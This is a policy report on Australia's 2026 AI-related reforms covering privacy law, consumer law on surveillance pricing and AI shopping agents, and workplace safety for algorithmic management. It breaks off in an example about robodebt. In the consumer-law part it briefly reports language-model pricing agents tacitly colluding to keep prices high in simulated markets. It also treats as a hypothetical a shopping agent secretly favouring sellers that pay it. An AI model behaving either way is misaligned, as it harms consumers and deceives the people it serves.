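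The test would apply to any use of data after the law begins, including conversations Banksia collected years earlier. It would not apply to training that finished before the law begins, which gives companies a reason to train early. The draft leaves the starting dates blank.

### Smart glasses and connected cars

The privacy reform package has a much broader agenda than the public debate suggested, according to one of the first reviews of it, Ford's *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* (2026), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The law firm Hamilton Locke agrees in its guide, *Avoiding the regulatory whack-a-mole* (2026). Much of the public debate has been about smart glasses, which can film people without their noticing.

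The draft has no special rules for smart glasses. Thomsons notes that the government prefers rules that apply to any technology and is not proposing import bans. The manufacturer would have to handle the footage fairly and get consent before creating a face template from it. But the Act mostly does not apply to private individuals, so a man who films strangers on a train for his own amusement would not breach it. The strangers could sue him only if the invasion of privacy was serious.

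The Attorney-General's Department asked the public five questions about emerging technology, including whether people can meaningfully consent when they don't know someone is recording them. It also asked whether victims need better ways to have footage removed. The answers could lead to further changes.

Rowland named connected cars, which send data about their drivers to the manufacturer, as a growing risk. The paper mentions them in its introduction but not in any of the five questions. But under the new rule on location tracking, a manufacturer would generally need the driver's consent to keep a record of a car's journeys, and it is unclear how it would get consent from a teenager who borrowed the car.

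### Cost, vagueness and small companies

Allens expects the reforms to significantly affect companies' operations and compliance work. A company would have to find out what personal information it holds, including inferences made by its AI models, and reconsider each use. *Tranche 2 privacy reforms* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wotton Kearney, puts planning for the fair and reasonable test on its "do later" list, along with mapping data and destroying any the business no longer needs.

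Rowland replies that better privacy builds trust and is "good for business". The department also argues that a single test is simpler than the rules it replaces, and that processors would have fewer duties. Those savings are plausible for a company with a straightforward business but less likely for an AI developer, whose uses of data are the ones that need careful weighing. The consultation paper asks businesses about the practical impact but doesn't estimate the cost.

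The test is also vague. Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether Banksia's plan was fair, and the company would not know who was right until the Commissioner or a court decided. The government says that a flexible test can keep up with technology and that the OAIC will publish guidance with practical examples. The present law is also imprecise, since it depends on what people would "reasonably expect". But the government has presented the reforms as a response to AI, and a worked example on AI training would have removed a good deal of doubt.

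Small businesses would mostly remain exempt. The 2023 review proposed ending their exemption, and the government agreed in principle, but the draft keeps it, rewriting only the rule that brings small businesses under the Act if they buy or sell personal information. The exemption would spare businesses such as hairdressers the cost of a privacy programme, but it would also cover small AI start-ups that don't share their users' data.

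### Nineteen days to comment

The government released the draft a month and a half after the July announcement, a time that the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' guide *Privacy reset on a deadline* (2026) calls a "record". The public then had 19 days to respond, until 18 September. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation web notice, *Privacy Reform* (2026), encouraged submissions of around 1,000 words on a 54-page bill and a 42-page paper. For most of that time, the government was also consulting on the digital duty of care, which affects many of the same companies and charities.

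The department points out that it had already received about 900 submissions over several years of consultation and now wanted to know only how the measures would work in practice. That is a fair answer for the older proposals, but a weaker one for the 11 measures that did not come from the review. Seven of those concern the regulator's efficiency, and the paper describes the planned changes to the regulator's powers without draft wording, so lawyers could not check how the changes would work.

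## Does consumer law cover personalised prices and AI agents that shop?

Privacy law limits what a company may do with a customer's data, and the Australian Consumer Law limits how it may treat her when she shops. The consumer law covers AI products too, but it mostly controls what a business tells its customers and rarely controls the price. A shop can usually charge one customer more than another without telling her, but it breaks the law if it lies about a personalised price. If an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the customer often has a claim against somebody, though she may struggle to work out whom.

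### The protections that matter for AI

The most important rule bans misleading or deceptive conduct in business. A business can break it while acting honestly and reasonably. If a furniture shop's chatbot invents a 60-day return policy, the shop has misled its customer, even if another company built the chatbot. Some businesses argued that this could discourage small firms from using AI, because language models sometimes make things up. In the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025), officials replied that a business must make sure its tools are fit for purpose.

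The shop may be able to recover its loss. In one of the review's examples, a small business pays A$1,000 a month for a ready-made support chatbot. Because the price is under A$100,000, the business counts as a consumer under the law and can claim against the supplier if the chatbot was not fit for its purpose.

A business can also mislead customers by staying silent, but only if they could reasonably expect it to disclose the information. A shop's chatbot may recommend a fridge from the shop's own range without mentioning that a rival sells it for less. If the shop lets customers believe that the chatbot compares prices across retailers, failing to mention the lower price could be unlawful.

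The law also bans unconscionable conduct, which means behaviour far outside what society accepts in business, such as using a trick to get into elderly people's homes and then pressing them to buy. Courts set a high bar for this, and driving a hard bargain does not meet it.

The law also covers standard contracts that customers must take or leave. A term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, goes further than the business reasonably needs, and would cause the customer real detriment. A court can strike out an unfair term and impose a penalty. So (2026) reported in *ACCC takes Amazon AU to Federal Court over Prime subs terms* that the ACCC sued Amazon's Australian arm in July 2026 under the newer penalty rules. That case is about subscription terms, but the same test would apply to a term that made users responsible for every mistake their AI shopping agent made.

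Buyers also get consumer guarantees. Goods must be of acceptable quality, match their description and do what the seller said they would. The supplier of a service must use due care and skill, and the service must be fit for its purpose. If a guarantee isn't met, the customer can get a remedy such as a repair, a refund or compensation.

A manufacturer is liable for injuries from goods that are less safe than people are entitled to expect. This clearly covers injuries from a robot vacuum cleaner that catches fire, but it may not cover distress that a talking toy causes a child, because the Act's definition of personal injury excludes mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness. The Treasury found some legal support for a broader reading, but no court had yet applied this part of the law to psychological harm.

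### What the Treasury review found

The Treasury consulted for four weeks in late 2024 and published its report in October 2025. It concluded that the law was "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI, that the ACCC needed no special new powers, and that Australians had protections similar to, and sometimes better than, those in the EU, Britain and Singapore. It also found three places where the law was unclear or might need to be changed.

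- **Goods or services.** The two have different guarantees, and the rules on dangerous defects cover only goods. A speaker with a built-in assistant is clearly a good, but a chatbot that runs on a distant server and costs A$30 a month looks more like a service. The Australian Treasury suggested adding to the list of things that the law expressly counts as goods.
- **Who the manufacturer is.** One company may make a device, another its app and a third the AI model inside. The Treasury thought a clearer definition of "manufacturer" would help to show what each company owes the customer.
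- **Defences.** A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that a product had no defect when it was supplied. That makes sense for a toaster, but the maker of a smart oven can send it a faulty update two years later. The Treasury said the defences might need technical changes for products that the maker still partly controls.

The first gap probably matters most to ordinary buyers, because it affects which rights they have in the first place.

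The review's favourable verdict depends partly on what it left out. It did not consider the separate consumer rules for financial products. It also treated new guarantees for software, such as a minimum period of updates, as out of scope, although consumer groups had said people needed updates to keep their products working. The Treasury consulted before shopping agents were common, so the people who made submissions had little experience of them.

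The government did not treat the gaps as urgent. In the Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), it called the fixes "a handful of minor changes" and promised to discuss them with the states and make them "when appropriate". Seven weeks later, federal and state consumer ministers agreed on priorities for 2026 that included unfair trading, scams and lithium-ion batteries, but not AI, according to the Treasury's *Consumer Affairs Ministers renew commitment to protecting consumers* (2025).

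### How surveillance pricing works

A shop that wants to set individual prices first collects data about a customer, such as what she has bought, where she is, which device she uses and how often she has looked at a product. A model trained on earlier sales then estimates how likely she is to buy at each price. The shop picks the price with the highest expected profit, which is the profit on a sale multiplied by the chance of making one. It may show her that price, or show everybody a high price and send her a personal discount. The shop then adds her decision to the model's data.

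Leigh, who leads this priority, used the example of a fridge in a speech in June 2026, the Australian Treasury's *Competition policy for invisible agents* (2026). One customer is calmly comparing models, while another's fridge broke down overnight. Suppose the fridge costs the shop A$700, and its model makes these (invented) estimates:

| Customer | Chance of buying at A$900 | Expected profit at A$900 | Chance of buying at A$1,100 | Expected profit at A$1,100 |
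|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | A$120 | 20% | A$80 |
| Urgent | 90% | A$180 | 80% | A$320 |

The shop makes most by charging the calm customer A$900 and the urgent one A$1,100.

Pricing that moves with demand is usually called dynamic pricing. A taxi app may charge double on New Year's Eve, but everyone who books the same trip at the same moment sees the same fare. With surveillance pricing, two people can see different prices at the same moment because of who they are. A company can do both at once. *AI and dynamic pricing* (Taylor, 2026) describes algorithms that respond to consumer behaviour as well as to demand and market conditions. A customer who sees a fare jump can't tell which kind of pricing caused it.

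### Who pays more and who pays less

Economists have long argued that individual prices can help some buyers. If the shop selling the fridge has equal numbers of calm and urgent customers and must choose one price, it makes more money at A$1,100. Compared with that single price, individual prices save the calm customers A$200 and cost the urgent ones nothing extra. Some people who could not afford the fridge at A$1,100 can now buy one. Student discounts work in much the same way, and few people object to them.

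But the result depends on the mix of customers. If the shop has five calm customers for every urgent one, its best single price is A$900. With individual prices, urgent customers would then pay A$200 more, and nobody would pay less. The result also depends on competition. If three shops can all tell that a customer is comparing prices, they may undercut each other to win her. If only one shop has the data, it can keep most of the gain.

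*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, reports a field experiment with ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment website that sells subscriptions to employers. The site showed each new customer one of ten monthly prices at random, from US$19 to US$399. Dubé and Misra used the results, and the details customers gave when they registered, to train a model that set a price for each customer. They then tested the model's prices on another group of new customers. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers were better off, but customers as a group lost because those who paid more lost more than the others gained.

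The 60% figure compares individual prices with the most profitable single price. That single price was well above the US$99 that ZipRecruiter had been charging, so a customer who "gained" might still have paid more than before. The buyers were businesses that had answered questions openly. A supermarket that tracks households could have far more data, and its customers might not know that it was setting individual prices.

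Leigh's main objection is that individual prices make it harder to shop around. A common price gives people a benchmark, and without one, he said, every buyer could end up in "a private auction". He also worried that people who are less comfortable with technology would pay more. The consumer group CHOICE similarly argues in *Have your say on surveillance pricing* that shoppers cannot see what other people pay, so they rarely know when their own price has been personalised. The difficulty of comparing prices seems the stronger half of the case against individual prices. Comparison normally stops a shop from charging too much, and individual prices weaken that check even for people who get a discount.

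It is unclear how common the practice is in Australia. CHOICE's survey asked the public for tip-offs about businesses that might be doing it, which suggests firm evidence was still scarce in August 2026.

### When a personalised price is legal

Australian law does not generally require a business to charge everyone the same price. But CHOICE slightly overstates the point when it says that no laws prevent surveillance pricing. Discrimination law generally stops a shop from charging someone more because of their race or sex, and the ban on misleading conduct applies to anything the shop says about its prices. The draft privacy bill's fair and reasonable test could also limit the data a shop uses.

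A shop would therefore probably break the law if it told a customer who urgently needed a fridge that A$1,100 was its "best price" while offering the same fridge to others for A$900. The case would be much weaker if the shop showed her A$1,100 and said nothing else, because she would have to persuade a court that she could reasonably expect the shop to mention the lower price. The Treasury review warned that setting prices this way without customers' knowledge "may lead to" more misleading conduct, but it did not say that secrecy alone was illegal.

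Discounts are riskier for the shop. On 4 December 2026, Justice O'Bryan of the Federal Court of Australia found in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd* (2026) that a supermarket's "was/now" price ticket was misleading because the product had not been offered at the "was" price for a reasonable period. The case did not involve AI, but a shop that sets a new price for every visitor may have no usual price at all, so a message such as "was A$1,100, now A$900 just for you" could be hard to defend.

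The ban on unconscionable conduct would help only in extreme cases. Charging A$200 more to somebody whose fridge has broken down is unkind, but shops have always charged more for convenience. A court might think differently about software that looked for signs of dementia and raised the price when it found them.

### When an AI agent buys the wrong fridge

Shopping agents are already available. Microsoft has begun to let Americans complete purchases inside its Copilot assistant, and Visa and Mastercard are building systems that let approved agents pay within limits the customer sets. Leigh expects agents to benefit busy parents, people with limited English, and small shops that an agent can find more easily than a person can.

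Suppose a customer named Priya asks an agent for a quiet fridge under A$1,000 that fits a 70-centimetre gap. The agent buys one for A$980, but it is 75 centimetres wide.

The contract is almost certainly between Priya and the shop. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to a contract, and Australian law on electronic transactions accepts contracts that automated systems make without a human checking each one. Priya told the agent to buy and gave it her card. It would be harder to say she was bound if she had asked only for suggestions, or if the agent had spent A$3,000. Courts have had little chance to settle such cases.

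Who must pay her back depends on what went wrong.

| What happened | Whom Priya should probably claim against | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The shop listed the fridge as 70 cm wide | The shop | The fridge does not match its description |
| The listing was right and the agent misread it | The agent's provider | It did not supply the service with due care, or the service was not fit for its purpose |
| The shop's own chatbot told the agent that the fridge would fit | The shop | A business is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers |
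| The agent promised the best deal but favoured shops that paid it | The agent's provider | It misled her about how it chose |
| The agent never promised the lowest price, and another shop was cheaper | Probably nobody | Neither company said anything untrue |

In the first case, Priya can rely on the guarantee that goods match their description, which does not require her to prove that anybody was misled. This helps her because no human read the listing. The ban on misleading conduct developed around people who form false beliefs, so under that ban a shop might argue that software does not believe anything. The answer is probably that the listing would have misled a person and that Priya lost money because of it.

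In the second case, the shop has done nothing wrong and does not have to take back a fridge just because it doesn't fit. Priya must turn to the agent's provider, which may be a foreign company whose terms tell users to check every purchase. The provider cannot use such terms to cancel the consumer guarantees, but it can argue that a careful user would have checked the width. With only a A$60 return fee at stake, she may well decide not to pursue it.

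A Canadian ruling provides a precedent for the third case, though it does not bind Australian courts. In 2024, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Leigh wants the same principle to apply to shopping agents.

The fourth case worries him most, because a paid preference in a friendly answer can look like advice. Australian courts have already dealt with a similar practice at Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices. Trivago told people it would help them find the best deal, but its algorithm gave weight to how much booking sites paid it and often put a more expensive offer on top. In 2022 a court ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million. The Treasury review cites the case as evidence that existing law can deal with algorithms.

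Trivago's users could scroll down to see the cheaper rooms, but an agent may show Priya only one fridge, or buy one without showing her any. In the speech published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh therefore suggested that regulators might have to become "machine shoppers". The ACCC could send out test agents that ask for the same fridge at the same time, with some appearing richer, more loyal or in more of a hurry than others, and check whether the price or ranking changes. He also wanted companies to keep records of an agent's instructions, data and changes, and to disclose commissions in a form that both people and machines can read. He did not mention a bill that would require any of this.

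Leigh described two further problems that consumer law handles less well. Sellers may learn which phrases or pictures push a product up an agent's list, and rewrite their pages accordingly. That is harmless if it makes listings more accurate, but it can become manipulation even when no single statement is false. Sellers' pricing agents may also learn to keep prices high without communicating, as researchers have seen language models do in simulated markets. Cartel law applies to some kind of agreement or cooperation between competitors, which might not exist in these cases.

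### The ACCC's case against Microsoft

The ACCC's best-known case involving AI is about how Microsoft sold Copilot. In October 2024, the company added Copilot to the home versions of Microsoft 365, its office software package, in Australia. It raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. It used two emails and a blog post to tell existing subscribers about the increase and their option to cancel.

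Customers could also choose Microsoft's "Classic" plans, which kept the old features at the old price, without Copilot. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, they could find these plans only by going to their account, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had deliberately hidden the cheaper plans and misled about 2.7 million people.

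Microsoft apologised and offered refunds shortly afterwards, as iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reported. Customers who moved to a cheaper plan by the end of 2025 could claim refunds of payments made after 30 November 2024, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Microsoft apologizes to 3 million Australian users for unfair business practices*. The case continued after the apology, as the ACCC was also seeking penalties and court orders. There was no sign of a judgment or settlement by 5 December 2026.

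Microsoft could face a large penalty. The maximum for each breach is the highest of A$50 million, three times the benefit, or, if a court cannot work out the benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach. If all 2.7 million customers had paid the extra A$40 or A$50 for one year, Microsoft would have received between A$108 million and A$135 million, and three times that would be more than A$300 million. The real benefit was probably smaller, because some customers wanted Copilot and some would have ignored the cheaper plan.

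Britain's competition regulator opened a similar investigation in July 2026, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026).

The Microsoft case supports the Treasury's view that old rules can deal with new products, because the ACCC needed no AI law to bring it. But the ACCC relied heavily on Reddit discussions and on complaints from consumers, who had found the Classic plans while cancelling. Millions of people had received much the same emails and could compare their experiences. If Microsoft had quietly quoted each customer a different price, customers would have had much more trouble spotting a pattern.

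### The ban on unfair trading practices

Shortly before the July statement, Parliament passed the biggest recent change to consumer law, a ban on unfair trading practices. The ban passed on 2 July 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027, according to the Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026). The government had been consulting on the idea since 2023, so the ban did not result from the AI priorities.

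A business will break the new law if it manipulates a consumer, or unreasonably distorts the setting in which she makes a decision, in a way that causes or is likely to cause her detriment. The detriment can be lost time or frustration as well as lost money. *Fair enough*, a guide by the law firm Sparke Helmore, gives examples such as false countdown timers, buttons that make people feel guilty for saying no, and subscriptions that take one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Businesses must also show compulsory transaction fees next to the base price and let customers who subscribed online cancel online.

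These rules will apply to some uses of AI. A shop might use a model to identify a customer who buys in a panic late at night, and show only her a message that stock is running out. Existing law bans the message if it is false. If it is true but timed to exploit her habit, she has a better argument under the new law than under existing law.

The ban less clearly covers a personalised price that involves no other tricks. Charging someone a higher price does not obviously manipulate them. But the law lists failure to disclose important information as a possible unfair practice, and many customers would think it important that the shop had raised the price just for them. The Act does not define "manipulate" or "unreasonably distort", so judges will have to decide.

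Business groups disliked this vagueness. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), the Australian Industry Group feared that courts might later rule against ordinary marketing, and a Law Council committee doubted that the gap in the law existed. Gilbert + Tobin's *Dark patterns to face the light of day* explains that the Treasury considered a specific rule on dynamic pricing in 2024 but left it out of the draft because the ban on misleading conduct already covered the practice. That reasoning holds when a shop misdescribes its prices, but not when it says nothing about how it sets them.

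### What has followed the promise to "examine options"

By 5 December 2026, there was no sign of a government consultation paper on surveillance pricing or agentic commerce. The Treasury did consult in 2026 on extending the unfair trading ban to small businesses, and on clearer prices and loyalty schemes in supermarkets. The supermarket work could become relevant because loyalty schemes provide a lot of data for personal offers, but the Australian Treasury's *Putting consumers first* (2026) shows that this work began six months before the July statement and arose from an inquiry into grocery prices.

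Leigh's account of the government's consumer measures had changed little by 21 November. *Know Your Consumer Rights This Black Friday and Cyber Monday* (Leigh, 2026) listed higher maximum penalties of A$100 million, more money for the ACCC, a ban on price gouging, and the unfair trading reforms. It did not mention surveillance pricing or AI agents. Higher penalties would make companies more careful about misleading customers, but would not deter conduct that is legal.

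CHOICE had by then started a petition for stronger AI laws, and its *Sign the petition for safe, fair and accountable AI* lists individual prices first among its examples of how AI could shift power from consumers to large companies. In *Countdown is on until unfair is illegal* (2026), the Consumer Policy Research Centre, a research and advocacy body, had welcomed the unfair trading law as a major step forward. But when the law was still a draft, the centre had asked the government either to add rules on personalised and dynamic pricing or to say when it would consider them. The July promise to examine options met only part of that request.

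## What is being done about AI safety at work?

The workplace priority, like the consumer law priority, had produced no new federal rules by early December 2026. A forum of government, employers and unions is responsible for it but cannot make binding rules. But employers' existing safety duties apply to AI because they cover almost anything at work that could hurt people. Most of these duties are in state law, and New South Wales has passed the first Australian law on the safety risks of software that manages staff.

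### The forum

The forum's official name is the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, which differs slightly from the name in the July statement. A federal directory classifies it as a "non-statutory advisory structure" (Australian Government, *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum*). It can advise ministers and agree on guidance, but an employer who ignored that guidance would break the law only if doing so breached another legal duty.

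The Australian Government lists the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, as chair, with 11 other members. According to AAP's *Canaries in AI coalmine still chirping, jobs data shows*, they include the secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions and the chief executives of two large employer groups, the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Industry Group.

The forum the ministers pointed to first met in Adelaide on 29 April 2026, almost three months before their July statement. The day before the meeting, Rishworth listed its five themes in *AFR Workforce Summit, Sydney* as trust, capability, transparency, safety and productivity. She added that cooperation between the three sides "does not, and should not, involve a right of veto".

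The members discussed the theme of trust first. Rishworth said in a later speech, *Future Skills Organisation AI Forum*, that they then began to develop guidance on how to introduce AI well. There was no sign of finished guidance by 5 December.

Rishworth's department, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, is also looking for gaps in workplace law. Its internal papers, released as *AI and the Digital Transformation of Workplaces*, show that the analysis covers safety law and the Fair Work Act 2009, the main federal law on employment. Officials planned to consult the forum and then publish the analysis, although they noted that the government would decide whether to publish it. The analysis may matter more than the guidance because it could lead to changes in the law.

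### The duties employers already have

Under the model work safety laws, a business must remove risks to health and safety or, if it cannot, reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. The duty protects both employees and contractors, and covers physical and mental health. Risks to mental health, which lawyers call "psychosocial" risks, include excessive workloads and too little control over one's work.

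Safe Work Australia, which writes the model laws, released guidance on AI on 23 July 2026, according to Thomsons' *AI at work*. The guidance explains existing duties and does not add new ones. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) lists ways software can harm or protect workers. For example, a monitoring system can check that a truck driver takes enough rest breaks, but it can also exhaust people who know they are always being monitored. Software that allocates tasks may push staff to work faster. Employers may also introduce a system for safety and later use it to discipline people.

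The duty therefore applies when a rostering program gives a nurse a late shift followed by an early one. The hospital has to look for that risk and control it, perhaps by setting a minimum break that the program cannot override. It would have the same duty if a human manager wrote the roster.

A business must also consult workers and their elected health and safety representatives before it introduces technology that may affect workers' health or safety, and give workers any training they need to use it safely. According to Safe Work Australia, the company that designs the technology must make it safe as far as is reasonably practicable and tell its business customers about the risks. However, the agency is still examining whether designers' duties properly cover risks from software, and a state inspector may find it hard to enforce those duties against a developer in California.

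The Fair Work Act adds some protections beyond safety. Employers must consult staff about roster changes and major changes at work, which can include new AI systems. If a worker claims that her employer treated her badly because of her sex or race, the employer has to prove that this was not the reason, even if software made the decision. Gig workers, who get jobs through an app, can have a human consider their case before the platform cuts them off.

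### A warehouse that raises its own targets

Suppose a warehouse in Sydney installs software that tells workers which items to collect and how fast. The first target is 100 items an hour. After any week in which most workers meet the target, the software raises it by 3%. The workers keep up because they are afraid of losing shifts. After 12 increases, the target is 143 items an hour, and each worker has about 25 seconds per item instead of 36. No manager chose that speed. (The warehouse and its numbers are invented.)

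The company cannot blame the software if somebody is hurt. Before switching the software on, the company should have considered how a target that kept rising might affect workers. They might lift with poor technique, skip drinks of water or lie awake worrying about the next day's score. The company must also consult the workers, who may know, for example, that one aisle has heavy boxes and a broken trolley.

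The simplest control is to cap the target. The company could also allow more time for heavy items, leave breaks out of the score, and let a supervisor lower the target on hot days. These measures would reduce output somewhat but need little new equipment, so the company would struggle to argue that they were impracticable. It could still measure speed and use the data to find workers who need help or badly placed shelves.

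According to Safe Work Australia, the model rules require a business to review its safety measures before a change, "such as a software update", that is likely to create a risk the measures may not control. This rule is harder to apply to a target that rises automatically, because nobody installs an update. The rule is better read as treating every increase in pace as a change, but the company might argue that nothing has changed since the first day. It could avoid this argument by assessing the highest speed the software can set before anyone has to work at it. If it does not, the workers' safety representative can ask for a review.

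### The New South Wales law

Workplace safety is mostly a matter for state law because the federal Parliament has no specific constitutional power over it. The Fair Work Act also generally leaves the states and territories to regulate workplace surveillance. A national employer may therefore have to follow different rules for the same software in different states.

New South Wales has moved first. Its parliament narrowly passed a law on "digital work systems" on 12 February 2026, according to the legal briefing *Australia* (Zhang, Handisurya and Budhwani, 2026). The law defines such a system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which is broad enough to cover a simple rostering program. A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of these systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

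There is a further duty for systems that allocate work. The text in the NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), an earlier print of the bill, requires a business to consider whether such a system creates any of four risks:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable measures of performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring
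- unlawful discrimination.

The lawyers' magazine LSJ lists the same subjects in its account of the final Act, *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*.

All four problems could arise in the Sydney warehouse. The workload is too heavy at 143 items an hour, the measure ignores the weight of the boxes, and the scanner may record every pause. A pregnant worker who slows down might lose shifts, which could be unlawful discrimination. The existing duty probably covered most of this, but a specific list would make it harder for the company to claim that it had never thought of the target as a safety issue.

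The bigger change is a new power for unions. Under the new law, union officials with permits to enter workplaces and investigate suspected safety breaches can require a business to give them reasonable help to inspect a relevant digital system. Workers cannot see from their scanners how the warehouse's software calculates its target, but an official could ask the warehouse to show this. The official must suspect a breach and give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, according to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a guide from SafeWork NSW, the state's safety regulator.

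The Act received assent on 18 February, but at first only the provisions on preparing guidelines for the union power took effect. The rest, including the main duties, must wait until SafeWork NSW has consulted the public and published those guidelines, and the union power cannot start until at least a month after that. In *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations*, published after the national guidance came out in late July, the law firm HSF Kramer still described the changes as "impending". There was no sign of a start date by 5 December.

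SafeWork NSW has committed to hiring about 20 specialist inspectors for psychosocial risks, who will also look at digital systems, according to Holding Redlich, a law firm. The law may affect hundreds of thousands of businesses, so most employers will probably never meet one of these inspectors, which makes the unions' power more important.

### Victoria's surveillance proposals

Victoria has its own safety law, with duties similar to the national model, but its surveillance rules are weaker than those of some other states. A state parliamentary committee found that Victorian employers generally do not have to tell staff about monitoring. The committee made 18 recommendations in May 2025. That November, the state's Labor government supported 15 of them in principle (Lander & Rogers, *Victorian Government foreshadows tougher workplace surveillance laws*, 2026) and was still considering the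 other three (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, *Victorian Government backs landmark workplace surveillance reforms*).

On 20 July 2026, the same day as the federal ministers' statement, Victorian Labor promised what it called the toughest workplace surveillance laws in the country. Under the plan, set out in the Victorian Government's *Big Tech Must Stop Spying On Workers At Work* (2026), employers would have to tell workers about monitoring, consult them before introducing it, and have a legitimate purpose for it. They could not use AI to track bathroom breaks, a limp or a pregnancy without a specific, legitimate reason. A person would have to review any significant automated decision that used surveillance data and affected a worker's rights.

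Under these rules, a Melbourne warehouse worker whose score dropped because she went to the toilet more often could have seen the data behind a decision to cut her shifts and had a manager review the decision. But the plan did not directly limit how fast the software could make her work, so she would still have depended on safety law for that protection.

Labor planned to introduce a bill only if it won the state election, but it lost on 28 November, as Xinhua's *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria* (2026) reports. The new Liberal-National government does not have to keep Labor's promise, so Victoria may adopt none of these rules.

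### The response to the House inquiry

A federal House of Representatives committee had already examined how digital technology was changing workplaces. The Australian Government (2026) responded to 21 recommendations in March 2026. It grouped them under capturing the benefits of AI, spreading those benefits and keeping people safe, but did not mark any as accepted or rejected. It responded to the Senate's AI committee in much the same way a few weeks later.

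The government mainly argued that existing laws already cover the committee's concerns, including surveillance, discrimination and heavier workloads. Employers who use AI keep all their legal duties and "cannot shift liability to AI systems". This is a useful statement of the law, but a warehouse worker could not learn from it how to find out why her target had risen.

The government accepted that it needed "further analysis and consultation" to check that the protections work in practice. It pointed to the department's study of gaps in the law and to a review of the model safety laws, which was due to report to ministers in mid-2026. According to HSF Kramer, unions and industry gave that review differing views on whether AI needs more safeguards.

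### What is known about harm and benefit

Software that allocates work, sets its pace and monitors workers is often called algorithmic management. The figures the government cites are mostly about the AI tools that workers use to do their jobs, rather than this kind of software.

In her April speech, Rishworth cited London School of Economics research in which workers trained in AI saved 11 hours a week, while untrained workers saved 5. The gap may be partly because employers chose to train the staff who had the most use for AI. A 2025 study by Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency, estimated that generative AI could assist with around 55% of tasks across the Australian workforce and automate 13% on average. These estimates of the technology's potential don't measure whether workers end up safer or more tired.

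Rishworth also cited a study in the *Harvard Business Review* that found generative AI tools consistently intensified work instead of reducing it. This suggests that time saved on one task can lead to demands for more work. But people who write reports with a chatbot usually have more control over their pace than warehouse workers who follow instructions from a scanner.

The case for limiting automatic targets therefore rests mainly on hazards that safety regulators already recognise, such as fatigue and heavy workloads. It is reasonable to act on these hazards without waiting for a study of each new program. But the evidence does not show how many Australians algorithmic management has injured, or whether its safety benefits, such as enforced rest breaks for drivers, outweigh the harm. A study comparing injuries and output at similar warehouses with and without the software would be much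 more useful than another estimate of hours saved.

### What unions want and how employers answer

Unions want workers to have more say before an employer introduces AI. The Australian Services Union told Parliament's joint committee on AI that the current approach was "uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric", and asked for more openness about planned changes (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises 'uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric' AI rollout*). A report backed by the SDA, a union for retail and warehouse workers, warned of heavier workloads and wider surveillance, with no clear legal remedy for people who are harmed (reported in HRD's *Australia urged to act now on workplace AI before rules become unworkable*).

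Some unions also want employers to reach an agreement with staff before adopting AI. This would go well beyond current law, under which an employer that must consult has to listen to objections but can then go ahead, as long as the system is safe. If employers needed agreement, workers could hold out for a lower target, a share of the savings or a promise of no job losses. Employers would lose some control over their businesses, and a dispute could delay a system that made work safer.

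Employer groups have objected even to the more modest New South Wales law. In *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026), Business NSW warned that union officials could gain access to highly sensitive systems, including company emails, and argued that the state should not get ahead of the rest of the country. The concern about confidential data is fair, because a rostering system may hold medical details or customers' addresses. The requirement for a suspected breach limits speculative searches, and the guidelines could limit them further, for example by letting a business hide names. The objection to moving first is weaker, because the other governments have not agreed on a national rule for New South Wales to wait for.

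The two sides agree more on consultation than the argument over the New South Wales law suggests. The federal government's response to the House inquiry cites case studies from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which the people involved often credited worker consultation with helping AI projects succeed. The successful projects may have had better managers, who also consulted more. But a warehouse that asks its staff about problems such as broken trolleys before setting a target will probably set a better one.

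## How would automated decisions by government be controlled?

The fifth July priority is about the government's own conduct. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland is to develop a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies, but there was no sign of a draft by 5 December 2026. The idea came several years earlier from a royal commission into "robodebt", a scheme in which a computer system used an unlawful calculation to claim debts from people who had received welfare payments.

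### How robodebt invented debts

People on unemployment benefits in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. Tax records usually show income over a longer period, often a whole year. To compare the two, robodebt divided a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose Jess earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing.

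| Period | What Jess earned each fortnight | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | Nothing | A$1,000 |
| Whole year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |

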